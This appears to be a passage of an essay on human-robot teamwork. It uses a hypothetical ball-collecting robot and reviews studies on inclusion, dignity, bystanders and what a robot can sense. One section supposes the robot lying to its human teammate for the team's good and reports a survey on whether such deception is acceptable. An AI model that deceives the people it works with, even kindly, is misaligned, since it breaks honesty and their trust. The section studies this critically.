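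Behaviour is hard to interpret too. Freedman and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which people hurried to reach a door that someone was holding for them. They take this as a wish to shorten the other person's wait. If Oscar speeds up when Walter starts helping, he may be returning a favour or he may be ashamed of being slow, and Walter's camera would record the same movement in both cases.

### Mood and the member who feels left out

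Mood has more established measures, and a robot can collect some of them during the task. *Strategies for the Inclusion of Human Members within Human-Robot Teams* (Sebo, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 26 groups of three people, mostly aged 16 or 17, who worked with a small talking robot called Jibo. The groups ranked household items by usefulness for survival. For the first 15 minutes, two members worked in one room and the third in another, each with a robot. All three then had 30 minutes to agree on a final list.

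This separation made the third person something of an outsider. The final lists were closer to the pair's original ranking, and teammates were less likely to name the outsider as someone they would like to work with again.

The researchers tried two ways of making people feel included. They made one person in each group the "robot liaison", the only one who could ask Jibo for information. Jibo also spoke supportively to each member by name about once every four and a half minutes, for example by telling someone that an idea was worth considering.

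The liaison role did not help. Liaisons rated their inclusion in the group 4.08 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.35 for the others. (The paper describes 5 as "strongly disagree", but its results only make sense if higher numbers mean more inclusion.) When the outsider was the liaison, the group adopted 32 per cent of the items that only the outsider had ranked highly, compared with 47 per cent when one of the pair was the liaison.

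One liaison said that being the only person allowed to question the robot made them more dominant. A special role may raise someone's standing while weakening their sense of belonging. This suggests that an action can have opposite effects on dignity and mood, which Wilson and colleagues group together under solidarity. Making Oscar the only person who can command Walter might have this effect in a larger team.

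The supportive remarks had a more encouraging but small effect. Sebo and colleagues measured how long each person spoke in the minute after Jibo supported them, and compared it with the minute after Jibo supported someone else. Outsiders spoke for about 0.7 seconds longer after being supported, while members of the original pair spoke for about 1.3 seconds less. Compared with the minute after a general remark by Jibo, outsiders spoke for 1.1 seconds longer and members of the pair for 0.9 seconds less.

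Outsiders clearly responded differently from the others, but a rough calculation from the reported spread suggests that their own gain of 0.7 seconds could be due to chance. Every group received the supportive remarks, so the experiment cannot show whether the remarks made anyone feel more included. People may talk more because they are included, or because they have to defend an idea.

Jibo sometimes misunderstood the conversation. When someone said the group shouldn't take a key, it praised the key as a good idea. A robot with better language understanding should make fewer such mistakes. Researchers would still need to include a comparison group that receives no support, and ask participants about inclusion, to learn whether accurate remarks improve the mood.

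### Misleading a teammate for the team's good

Walter could try to avoid the conflict between speed and dignity with a lie. It might tell Oscar that it needs practice with orange balls, so that he accepts help without feeling slow. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online about similar behaviour in a search-and-rescue team after an earthquake:

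- One teammate falsely reports that an area is clear, so that the other will search elsewhere.
- One teammate explains a roundabout route by naming a single blocked door, although the true explanation involves rubble in several other places.
- One teammate blocks the other's path, so that the other has to unlock a door the first wants to use.

Forty-nine people imagined misleading a human, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot. They used a five-point scale to rate how acceptable each action was, given its benefit to the team.

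Across all the scenarios, answers in all three groups had two peaks, one in favour and one against. People judged misleading a person almost identically whether a human or a robot did it. They were more tolerant when the robot was misled, and about 60 per cent of that group accepted the false explanation and the blocked path. Support for both of these actions fell when participants learned that their teammate would find out, but support for the false report about the cleared area hardly changed.

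An average would misrepresent such answers. If half of the people choose 2 out of 5 and half choose 4, nobody has chosen the average of 3. A robot that based its attitude to lying on this average would suit neither group. The researchers did not vary the benefit of the lie, so the two peaks don't show that either group refuses all trade-offs. Some opponents might accept a lie that saved ten lives, and some supporters might reject one that saved only a few seconds.

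Chakraborti and Kambhampati also used the phrase "untrue information" in their question about the blocked path, where nobody says anything untrue. This may have affected the answers to that question. Their participants only imagined the situations, so the survey cannot show how people react when a robot actually misleads them.

Wilson and colleagues don't include honesty among their four priorities, though they never claimed the list was complete. The survey suggests that many people would object to a robot that scored well on speed, dignity and mood by deceiving its teammate. Oscar might feel better when Walter claims to need practice, then feel much worse when he learns why it said so.

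### People outside the team

Experiments with onlookers capture only part of what bystanders experience. The people who watched simulated robots online were somewhat like the spectators at the ball field, but the researchers asked them which team they would like to join, and a spectator who admires a robot team may still resent having to walk around it.

Mott recommends that designers consider bystanders as well as the people a robot is working with. In a survey for the dissertation, participants played the role of designing a team robot's behaviour and judged how it should respond to sexist language. They objected to bad responses partly because such responses harm bystanders. On the ball field, Walter's reply to a joke about Oscar would likewise affect everyone within earshot.

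Walter can directly measure some effects on bystanders, such as how long the next team waits, how close Walter comes to people and how often they step out of its way. But these measures need interpretation. A spectator may move aside out of courtesy or fear, and a three-minute delay may matter less to a team that is still changing its shoes. Asking people afterwards would help, but those whom the robot disturbed most may already have left, in which case the survey would make Walter look more welcome than it is.

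### What could Walter sense in time?

To choose well on the field, Walter needs information before it acts, or at least before it repeats a mistake.

| Objective | Available during the job | Usually needs a question |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Elapsed time, idle time, balls left | Whether the pace felt comfortable |
| The next team's booking | Time left, players at the gate | How much a delay would matter to them |
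| Dignity | Whether Oscar accepts or refuses help | Whether he felt respected or humiliated |
| Mood | Who talks and for how long | Warmth, inclusion, wish to work together again |
| Fair shares | Balls collected, distance travelled | Whether the division felt fair |
| Effect on spectators | Detours, distance from the robot | Whether they felt safe and welcome |

Walter can act directly on the measures of speed and waiting. It can count balls and measure distances just as easily, but Oscar has to say which kind of equality he considers fair. For dignity and mood, Walter can observe only behaviour that has several possible explanations. Oscar's refusal of help is the most useful of these signs, because Walter can respect it without knowing the reason.

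Adding more sensors to measure Oscar's dignity may also harm it. Some of Mott's participants raised concerns about privacy and surveillance when they considered robots that respond to people's misconduct, and Oscar might feel the same about a robot that scans his face for signs of shame.

Questionnaires can guide the robot's general habits, even though the answers come too late for the action they describe. But one answer at the end of a shift covers many actions. If Oscar says that he felt disrespected, his answer doesn't show whether he minded the unrequested help, a badly timed question or a spectator's joke. The designer could randomly assign Walter to ask first on some days and help at once on others, then compare Oscar's ratings.

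Suppose Oscar's daily ratings have a standard deviation of one point and asking first raises them by half a point on average. The designer would need about 63 days of each habit for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is roughly half a year of working days, and Oscar may have grown used to Walter by then. Collecting ratings from many pairs of workers would be quicker, but the result would describe the average teammate, who may differ from Oscar.
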